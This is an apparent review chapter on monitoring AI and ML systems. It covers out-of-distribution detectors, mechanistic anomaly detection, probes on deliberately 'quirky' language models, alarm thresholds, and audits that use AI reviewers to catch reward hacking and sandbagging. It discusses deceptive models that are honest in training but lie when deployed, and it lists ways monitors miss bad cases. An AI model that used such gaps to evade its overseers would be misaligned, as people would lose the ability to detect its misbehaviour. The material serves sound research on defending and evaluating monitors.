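Which monitor looks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues had the highest recall by a clear margin for the networks' errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on a standard out-of-distribution benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

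Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the box monitor raised its average recall from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. These images are outliers that stretch the boxes, and one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving them out requires no new labels, because the training images are already labelled. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on landing aircraft by camera, also judges monitors by whether they anticipate the model's errors.

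### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure

Detectors are also far from perfect at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better formulas won't fix this. Some detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is. Neither shows whether the input came from a different source from the training data.

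In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's activations for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated how much such overlap limits every detector of this kind by fitting a linear classifier to activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A deployed detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. They treat the gap between this classifier's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those activations can remove. For ImageNet and a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the gap was still over 5 percentage points for the largest model they tested. This limit is an estimate, because a more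 flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

Much of the remaining error came from activations that don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

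Detectors based on uncertainty flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it may fit several ImageNet classes, so the classifier is unsure even though such pictures are common in the training data. These detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating familiar images with several valid labels from unfamiliar images. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

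Li and colleagues got a worse result with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the detectors accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other collections.

Some of these failures matter less to an operator who is looking for errors. The classifier may well misclassify a picture with several valid labels, so an alarm about its uncertainty could be useful. SNLI, one of the two text collections, uses the same task BART was trained on. If BART answered those examples correctly, an error monitor should not have flagged them.

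Li and colleagues also tested several proposed repairs. They gave a classifier for keyboards and porcupines a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. Another repair, training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images, lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which an operator would usually want it to handle.

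A more accurate model of the familiar data doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the familiar values exactly rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that unfamiliar values tend to be higher.

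### When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised at all

Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone also has mathematical limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call the task learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best result its type of classifier can achieve with more familiar examples. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

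The paper's first impossibility theorem covers every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, including those in which the two overlap. It shows that no algorithm can meet the standard across all of them, unless every classifier it can choose from flags the same inputs.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary users and a new group of attackers send exactly the same request for code that scans a network. The best policy is to accept every such request if 10% come from attackers, and to flag every one if 90% do. In each case, the best policy is wrong 10% of the time. A detector fitted only to ordinary users' requests has the same training data in both cases, so it has to treat the request the same way and will do badly in at least one.

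Ruling out overlap isn't enough. The second theorem assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, and still finds the task unlearnable under three conditions:

- the classifiers have limited flexibility, which the theorem measures by a quantity called the VC dimension;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar;
- for every input, at least one of the available classifiers would flag it.

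Fixed-size neural networks generally meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Roughly speaking, a finite sample of familiar inputs leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable in some cases. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can learn it. Detection is also learnable, under further conditions, when every unfamiliar input lies at least a fixed distance from the familiar ones. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single classifier that does nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on all the unfamiliar data that might accompany it.

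A language model could technically meet the first of these conditions, because the number of prompts of limited length is finite. But that number is so large that the guarantee is of little practical use. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere and need different ones for different settings.

The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so switching to a threshold-free metric doesn't avoid the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the same rate of improvement doesn't have to hold in every case. Even where detection is learnable, it doesn't identify the errors a model makes on familiar inputs.

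### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking instead whether a model produced an output for its usual reasons, however ordinary or strange the input looks. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model represents as true even when its output can't be trusted.

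In Christiano's example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally, it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is going to stay in the vault. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the model still predicts the same picture, so its output looks normal. But the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, no longer accounts for the prediction.

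The proposed procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted reference set, in which the diamond appears on camera only because it is really there.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction on the reference set.
3. For each new, untrusted case with the same output, test whether the explanation still applies.
4. Flag the case if it doesn't.

Nobody needs to know whether the diamond is safe in the new case. Labels are needed only for the reference set.

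In principle, this would remove false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles in its usual way. It would also catch some failures on inputs that look ordinary, such as the thief's swap. It would not catch mistakes that the model's usual mechanism produces, such as when a classifier that generally recognises frogs by their colour misses a brown one, or when a language model repeats a misconception it learned in training.

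Trusting the reference set means assuming that its outputs are correct and were reached in the right way. If the set includes an unnoticed case of camera tampering, the detector will treat tampering as a normal reason for an output. The set also has to cover the legitimate ways of reaching an output, or the detector will flag harmless ones that are missing from it.

Christiano hopes the method could even expose a model that is honest in training only because honesty helps it survive, and that starts lying once people are using it. Such a model would have a bad motive for answering the reference set correctly, but its answers there would vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stayed the same. Once it started lying, its answers would also vary with what it wanted people to believe. We don't yet know whether a detector could pick up that change.

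The second step is the main obstacle. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and warned that finding explanations for real models might be impossible. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, says another core problem is how to relate these anomalies to bad behaviour. A new way of solving a problem may be unusual but harmless.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a narrower version of the idea for aircraft. The monitor checks whether the internal features that the system's final stage relies on are present. If they are missing, it discards the prediction, even if the picture looks normal and the system is confident. This doesn't require a complete explanation, but the check would miss a misleading object that activated the right features.

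### Probes on models with a known quirk

Testing these ideas requires a model that gives wrong answers for a known reason. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned "Bob".

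| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one higher than it should be |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

With "Alice" in the prompt, a model should reject 21 + 35 = 66. With "Bob", it should accept it.

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stood for cases that people can check. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, which stood for cases where people can trust neither the model nor their own judgement. The researchers had the correct answers to both sets.

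A probe fitted to Alice's questions could learn to detect the correct answer or to predict what the model is about to say. The two match on Alice's questions but often differ on Bob's. On Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while some in later layers tracked the model's output.

The choice of layer therefore matters, and an operator would have to make it without labels from the untrusted cases. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on trusted questions was at least 95% as far above chance (0.5) as the best layer's. If the best layer reached 0.90, they would take the earliest layer that reached at least 0.88.

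They measured success as

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs like those in CCS, reached 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

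Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. On hard questions, the same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap for film and product sentiment and for hemispheres, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. An operator with labels only for the easy, trusted questions could not measure these differences.

CCS did worse, recovering 54%. It can also train on the untrusted questions without labels, but in this test doing so reduced the figure to 15%.

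The quirky models may also be easier to probe than a model that learned to mislead people over a long period of training. Most were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On the models where Mallen and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, the share that the best probe recovered was 76% with LoRA and 69% with full fine-tuning.

Later work tries to extract more than a single score. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model that can draw directly on the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combines activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was incorrect or evasive. That figure covers only bad outputs, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on good ones.

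### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags answers without correcting them. They fitted a probe to every layer using Alice's easy questions, and put the probes' scores for each question into a list. A new question's anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the lists for the trusted questions. This is closer to ARC's proposal than measuring raw activations, because the list shows how the model's assessment of an answer develops from layer to layer. However, it is still a statistical summary and doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

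The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was nearly perfect on most arithmetic tasks. On three tasks where the models' behaviour differed less between the two names, it scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

Fitting the detector required no examples of Bob's behaviour, but setting a threshold could be difficult. The detector learns what is normal from easy questions, so it may also give high scores to hard questions that the model answers honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which AUROC does not measure.

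Another weakness of the test was that every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well simply by reacting to a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fitted the detectors to prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detectors, whether the model was reasoning correctly or following a faulty rule. On Mistral-7B, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on all but one task.

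Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some used attribution patching to estimate how much replacing an attention head's output with its average would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. This requires neither the correct answer nor a matched prompt, so a live anomaly detector can use attribution scores as its input.

The best detectors fitted only to trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. An operator could fit these detectors after collecting a batch of traffic, but that would be too late to catch the first case of a new misbehaviour.

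The averages over all detectors varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the scores were low because Llama had not properly learned Bob's rules for hemispheres, implication or science questions, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. But it had learned them for populations and sentiment, where even the best detectors reached only 0.58 and 0.74. On modular addition, Mistral behaved much the same with both kinds of name, yet the detectors averaged 0.88, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the behaviour has changed much.

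The detectors also flagged correct answers that came from a faulty rule. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Bob's rule gives the right answer for it. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two rules agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. Under ARC's proposal, a detector should flag these correct answers, because the same rule will give the wrong answer for Sydney. An operator who checked only whether the answers were right would count these flags as false alarms.

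Using several detectors at once may not help much. The scores of the Mahalanobis detector and one based on sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed together. Detectors based on attribution correlated less with those based on activations (0.60), and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones failed. But simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

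No detector worked on every task with both models. Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests. Their tasks were simple and the triggers artificial, and they warn that performance on a real task could fall to chance. To check for this, an operator would need a test that closely resembles the real task and includes known examples of the misbehaviour.

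## Setting alarm thresholds and counting misses without labels

Probes and anomaly detectors produce scores, and an operator has to choose the score above which an alarm is raised. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the operator can control the false positive rate using unlabelled traffic alone, but can't tell from it how many bad cases score below the threshold.

### A million exchanges a day

Suppose a company's monitor scores a million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

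| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so reviewers would read about 112 alarms for each bad exchange they found. The reason is the *base rate*, which is how common bad cases are in the traffic. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 48%. In general,

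precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. When bad cases are this rare, raising recall to 100% only raises precision to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises it to 8.3%.

### What unlabelled traffic can fix

To get a false positive rate of about 1%, the operator can sort a recent day's scores and put the threshold at the 10,000th highest. Nobody has to read the exchanges. The share that raises an alarm is

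a = πr + (1 − π)f

and the operator knows only a. But if no more than 100 exchanges in a million are bad and a is 1%, f has to lie between 0.99% and just over 1%, whatever the recall is. The operator does need to know that bad cases are rare, but a rough idea is enough. Even if 1,000 in a million were bad, f would be at least 0.90%. In traffic like Goodfire's agent runs, where at least half were reward hacks, the alarm rate would reveal very little about false alarms.

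Unlabelled traffic is also plentiful, which makes the threshold more precise. With a sample of 1,000 exchanges, only ten lie above a 1% threshold, and the true false positive rate could be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100,000 exchanges, the range narrows to about 0.94% to 1.06%.

For the same reason, recall is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. At a false positive rate of exactly 1%, a monitor that caught none of the bad exchanges would raise 9,999 alarms a day, and one that caught them all would raise 10,099. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from day to day through chance alone. Averaging over several months would reduce this variation, but a slight change in what harmless users ask for could easily move the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points, which would change the daily count by about as much as catching all the bad exchanges instead of none.

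Resetting the threshold every day can also hide an attack. If 20,000 bad exchanges arrived in one day and all scored highly, a threshold set at the top 1% of that day's scores would still produce 10,000 alarms. A threshold fixed on an earlier day's traffic would produce roughly three times as many.

### Fitting the alarms to the reviewers

The company may be unable to review 10,000 alarms a day, so the table adds two stricter thresholds, with invented figures for how many bad exchanges each one catches.

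| False positive rate | Alarms a day | Bad exchanges caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,060 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 130 | 30 | 23% |

Unlabelled traffic provides the first two columns, and reviewers who judge every alarm at the 1% threshold can fill in the other two. They would then know that the 0.1% threshold catches two thirds as many bad exchanges as the 1% threshold. They still wouldn't know whether 90 is nine tenths or one tenth of all the bad exchanges.

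Another option is to keep the loose threshold and pass the alarms to a more expensive monitor, as in the Gemini cascade. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, checking every query with a language model comparable to the one being monitored could double the cost of running it. Suppose the second monitor also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Of the 10,089 alarms, it would keep 81 bad exchanges and about 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 45%. Precision would be lower if the same harmless exchanges tended to set off both monitors. Overall recall falls to 81%, because the second monitor misses nine bad exchanges in addition to the ten the first one missed.

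### Recall measured against another model

Developers often measure recall against a stronger model's classifications. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Anthropic's Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude's output also includes the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

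These percentages would equal recall only if the stronger classifier flagged every bad conversation and no others. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 bad exchanges in the example, and self-assessment catches 78% of those, or about 62. The recall of self-assessment could then be from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20 it catches. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A comparison that treated the other methods' results as ground truth would count these discoveries as false alarms.

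Comparing the alarms from two monitors can also help estimate how many bad exchanges both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 bad exchanges among the first monitor's alarms and 60 among the second's, with 54 exchanges appearing in both sets. The second monitor caught 54 of the first one's 90, or 60%. If it also catches 60% of all bad exchanges, there are 60 / 0.6 = 100, so the first monitor's recall is 90%.

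The calculation requires labels only for alarms, but it assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. If both missed the same additional 90 bad exchanges a day, all the counts would stay the same, but the first monitor's true recall would be 47%. Two probes fitted to the same labelled examples could easily miss the same cases.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators may also want to know whether the monitored model is making more mistakes than it did in testing. Ordinary mistakes are usually much more common than attacks, and several methods use unlabelled traffic to estimate how often mistakes occur. These estimates are of little use for judging an alarm on rare cases, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.99% of exchanges, while the monitor in the example is correct on 99.0%.

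Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduce *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC) for classifiers. It has two steps:

1. On labelled examples of the old traffic, find the confidence threshold t for which the share of cases below t equals the share the classifier gets wrong.
2. On unlabelled new traffic, take the share of cases below t as the estimated error rate.

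Suppose a classifier with two classes gets eight of ten labelled cases right. Its confidence on the ten old cases and on ten new, unlabelled ones is:

| | Confidence, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Old cases | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 |
| New cases | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.75, 0.72, 0.64, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52, 0.50 |

Two of the old cases fall below a threshold of 0.65, which matches the number of errors. These needn't be the two cases the model got wrong, because ATC only matches the totals. Five of the new cases fall below 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. A simpler method uses the average confidence as the accuracy estimate. It works well on the old cases, where the average is 82%, but gives 71% for the new ones.

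Garg and colleagues compared such estimates with the true accuracy on many labelled datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with entropy as ATC's measure of confidence. Both methods first adjusted the classifier's confidence on the old data.

| Change in the data | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or drawn images | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
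| Living things, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Objects, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 |

In the rows for new kinds, the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, a classifier that learned the class "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. ATC was still the best method there, but an estimate that is off by 18 points could make a failing classifier look acceptable.

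ATC assumes that the share of cases below the threshold keeps matching the error rate. In a simple theoretical model, Garg and colleagues show that it does when a misleading clue becomes more or less common. They also describe changes that make ATC overestimate accuracy. If the world changed and a model kept giving an outdated answer with 99% confidence, the ATC estimate would stay the same even though accuracy had fallen.

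### Why no method works without an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new traffic without an assumption about what has changed, even with unlimited labelled data from the old traffic and unlimited unlabelled data from the new. Together with the old data and the new inputs, the assumption must allow only one relationship between the new inputs and their labels. If two are possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. The available data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong in at least one.

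For example, suppose a classifier diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs and in nobody else. Of 1,000 labelled patients, 500 had flu and 450 of those coughed. Of the 500 without flu, 150 coughed. The classifier was right about 450 + 350 = 800 patients, or 80%. A month later, 840 of 1,000 new patients cough, and nobody has tested them for flu. At least two explanations fit:

| | What stays the same | Patients with flu | Accuracy |
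|---|---|---|---|
| Flu has spread | How often people with and without flu cough | 900 | 88% |
| More coughing patients are coming in | How often people with and without a cough have flu | 650 | 77% |

If flu has spread, 810 of the 900 patients with flu cough, as do 30 of the 100 without it. The classifier is right about the 810 who have flu and cough and the 70 who have neither, which makes 880 patients. If instead more coughing patients are coming in, three quarters of the 840 who cough have flu, as before, and seven eighths of the 160 who don't cough are free of it. The classifier is then right about 630 + 140 = 770 patients.

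Statisticians call the spread of flu in this example *label shift* and the arrival of more coughing patients *covariate shift*. The operator can estimate accuracy correctly under either assumption, but can't tell from the list of coughs which one is true. Knowing about a flu epidemic would help, and so would testing a few patients.

### Agreement between models

If several models perform the same task, an operator can measure how often they agree without knowing which of them is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use this to estimate accuracy on new data:

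1. Take a set of networks trained for the same task. For each pair, measure how often they give the same answer on familiar inputs and how often they do on new ones.
2. Plot the two figures against each other for every pair and fit a line. The plot uses a *probit* scale, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%.
3. Take a network's accuracy on familiar inputs, which the operator knows from old labels, and use the same line to convert it into an estimate for the new inputs.

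For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the fitted line was

new = 0.870 × old − 0.239

An accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale, which the line maps to 1.192, or an accuracy of 88.3%. A line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so using labels would have changed the estimate by less than one percentage point.

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Baek and colleagues found this pattern by experiment but have not proved that it holds in general. On datasets where it held, their estimates were within two percentage points of the true accuracy on average. On images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, both agreement and accuracy were too scattered to fit a line well. An operator can see scattered agreement without labels, and would then know not to trust the estimate.

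The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, and not for older methods such as random forests. Most of the experiments also used at least 150 networks for each dataset, far more than most operators have for one task. Treating the rate of disagreement between two networks as the error rate requires only those two, but it misses cases where both give the same wrong answer, and it can be much less accurate. When Garg and colleagues tried it on Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

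### Raising an alarm when errors increase

ATC and agreement estimate accuracy on a single batch of traffic. An operator monitoring a continuous stream wants an alarm soon after errors become more common, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily checks.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, deal with this by using bounds that hold at every moment at once, so the operator can check after each new case. Their method works as follows:

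1. Fit a second model to labelled data to predict how large the main model's error will be on a given input.
2. On other labelled data, choose one cut-off for a large true error and another for a large predicted error. Most inputs above the predicted cut-off should also be above the true one.
3. On live traffic, track the share of inputs above the predicted cut-off.
4. Subtract the share that were false positives on the labelled data, along with a margin for chance. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the share of correctly flagged large errors in the labelled data, plus another margin.

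Suppose the second model flags 10% of all labelled cases, and these flags consist of large errors (9% of all cases) and false flags (1%). With an invented margin of one percentage point for each estimate, the alarm level is 9 + 1 = 10%. If the second model flags 12% of live traffic, subtracting the 1% of false flags and two one-point margins gives a lower bound of 12 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 9%. This is below the alarm level, so there is no alarm. If it flags 16%, the lower bound is 13% and the alarm goes off.

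The operator chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and Amoukou and colleagues prove that the method stays within it. Their proof assumes that the share of cases the second model flags even though the main model handles them well is no higher in live data than in the labelled data. Unfamiliar but harmless traffic could violate this assumption. The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the main model starts failing on inputs for which the second model predicts a small error, the alarm may never go off.

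In tests on four datasets with artificial changes, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The second model predicted the exact size of errors poorly, but the method only needs it to separate large errors from small ones. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful changes, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Real changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier on 2014 census data from each US state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the method detected just 48% of the harmful changes, after about 430 cases on average. They counted any rise in the error rate as harmful, however small, so some of the missed changes were less serious than "harmful" suggests.

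### Auditing a random sample

None of these estimates could reveal the ten bad exchanges that the monitor misses each day. Even doubling the number of bad exchanges to 200 would raise their share of the traffic by only 0.01 percentage points. Finding misses requires examining exchanges that raised no alarm.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The reviewer receives the cases that the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes inspect the model's activity at every token it generates.

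In the example, 5% of the unflagged exchanges is about 49,500 a day, nearly five times the number of alarms. Each of the ten misses has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the audit finds none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An audit that finds no misses is therefore weak evidence that there were none. If there had been 58 misses that day, the audit would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none, so by the usual 95% standard it can't rule out any number up to about 58. The monitor caught 90 bad exchanges that day, so its recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 100%.

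More days of auditing narrow the range. If the audit found no misses in a week, there could still have been 58, but that is only about eight a day. In a month with ten misses a day, the audit would find about 15 of the 300. From those 15, the operator could estimate that there were between about 6 and 16 misses a day and that recall was between 85% and 94%. This assumes recall stayed the same all month. An audit is too slow to catch a sudden drop unless the drop is large.

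The operator can also sample some exchanges more heavily than others. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 49,500 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. The operator uses half the audits on these, checking every second one, and half on the other 940,000, checking one in 38. This finds about four misses a day instead of one every two days. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator counts each miss from the high-scoring group as 2 and each from the rest as 38. Auditing only the high-scoring group would find even more misses, but it would never find attacks that the probe scores as harmless, such as some of those that Gemini rewrote as stories.

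A random sample can also help show whether the probes are worth having. According to the forum post, a readable internal signal isn't necessarily more useful for safety than a simple check of behaviour. In the example, bad exchanges are nearly 900 times as common among the alarms as among the other exchanges. An operator could run the same comparison on alarms from a simple text classifier.

### When the auditor is a model

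These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every bad exchange. In a system like OpenAI's, another model first judges each audited case, so that first verdict is a label rather than ground truth.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well five models audit transcripts of AI agents. Human reviewers had already labelled the transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

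An operator who knows the auditor's own error rates can correct such an estimate:

share of bad cases = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If 10% of transcripts are bad, an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of all transcripts. The true rate can be recovered by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by recall minus the false positive rate: (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%.

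The correction becomes unreliable when bad cases are much rarer than the auditor's mistakes. In the daily audit of 49,500 exchanges, this auditor would raise about 2,475 false alarms and find, on average, less than one real miss. If its actual false positive rate were 5.01% but the formula used 5%, the formula would overestimate the number of misses by a factor of about 14.

Even an auditor with a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise about five false alarms a day, or roughly ten for every real miss in the sample. Someone would have to investigate each alarm before counting it as a miss.

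Cases the auditor misses are harder to correct for, because the auditor may tend to miss the same kinds of exchange as the probe. If an auditor recognises 80% of bad exchanges in general but only 20% of those that got past the probe, the month's audit would find about three of the 15 misses it contains. An operator who corrected that count assuming 80% recall would estimate about 2.5 misses a day instead of ten.

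When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts. Hall and Thompson report that METR found one reviewing model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Such a reviewer is most likely to miss cases where the agent gives a plausible excuse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trend that could also make reviewers worse at recognising bad cases. If it does, their audits will find fewer misses and the probe will appear to improve.

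The operator can estimate the reviewer's error rates by having people check a sample of its verdicts, including some cases it called harmless. But bad cases are so rare in the unflagged exchanges that people would need to read a very large number of these exchanges to estimate the reviewer's recall among them.

### Testing on known bad cases

Developers can measure recall much faster on a set of known bad cases. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

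Recorded incidents are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose the company in the example saves the 90 bad exchanges that its monitor catches in a day and uses them to test a replacement. If the replacement catches 81 of them, its recall is 90% on the test but could be anywhere from 81% to 91% on all 100 bad exchanges, because the test leaves out the ten that the old monitor missed. The old monitor would score 100% on the same test, so the company might reject a better replacement. Adding misses found through random audits and users' reports makes the comparison fairer.

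Simulated cases can cover misbehaviour not yet seen in live traffic. However, in work at AISI, Griffin, Makins and colleagues found that measured miss rates depend heavily on how evaluators make the test cases (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026).

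## Behaviours that nobody can label reliably

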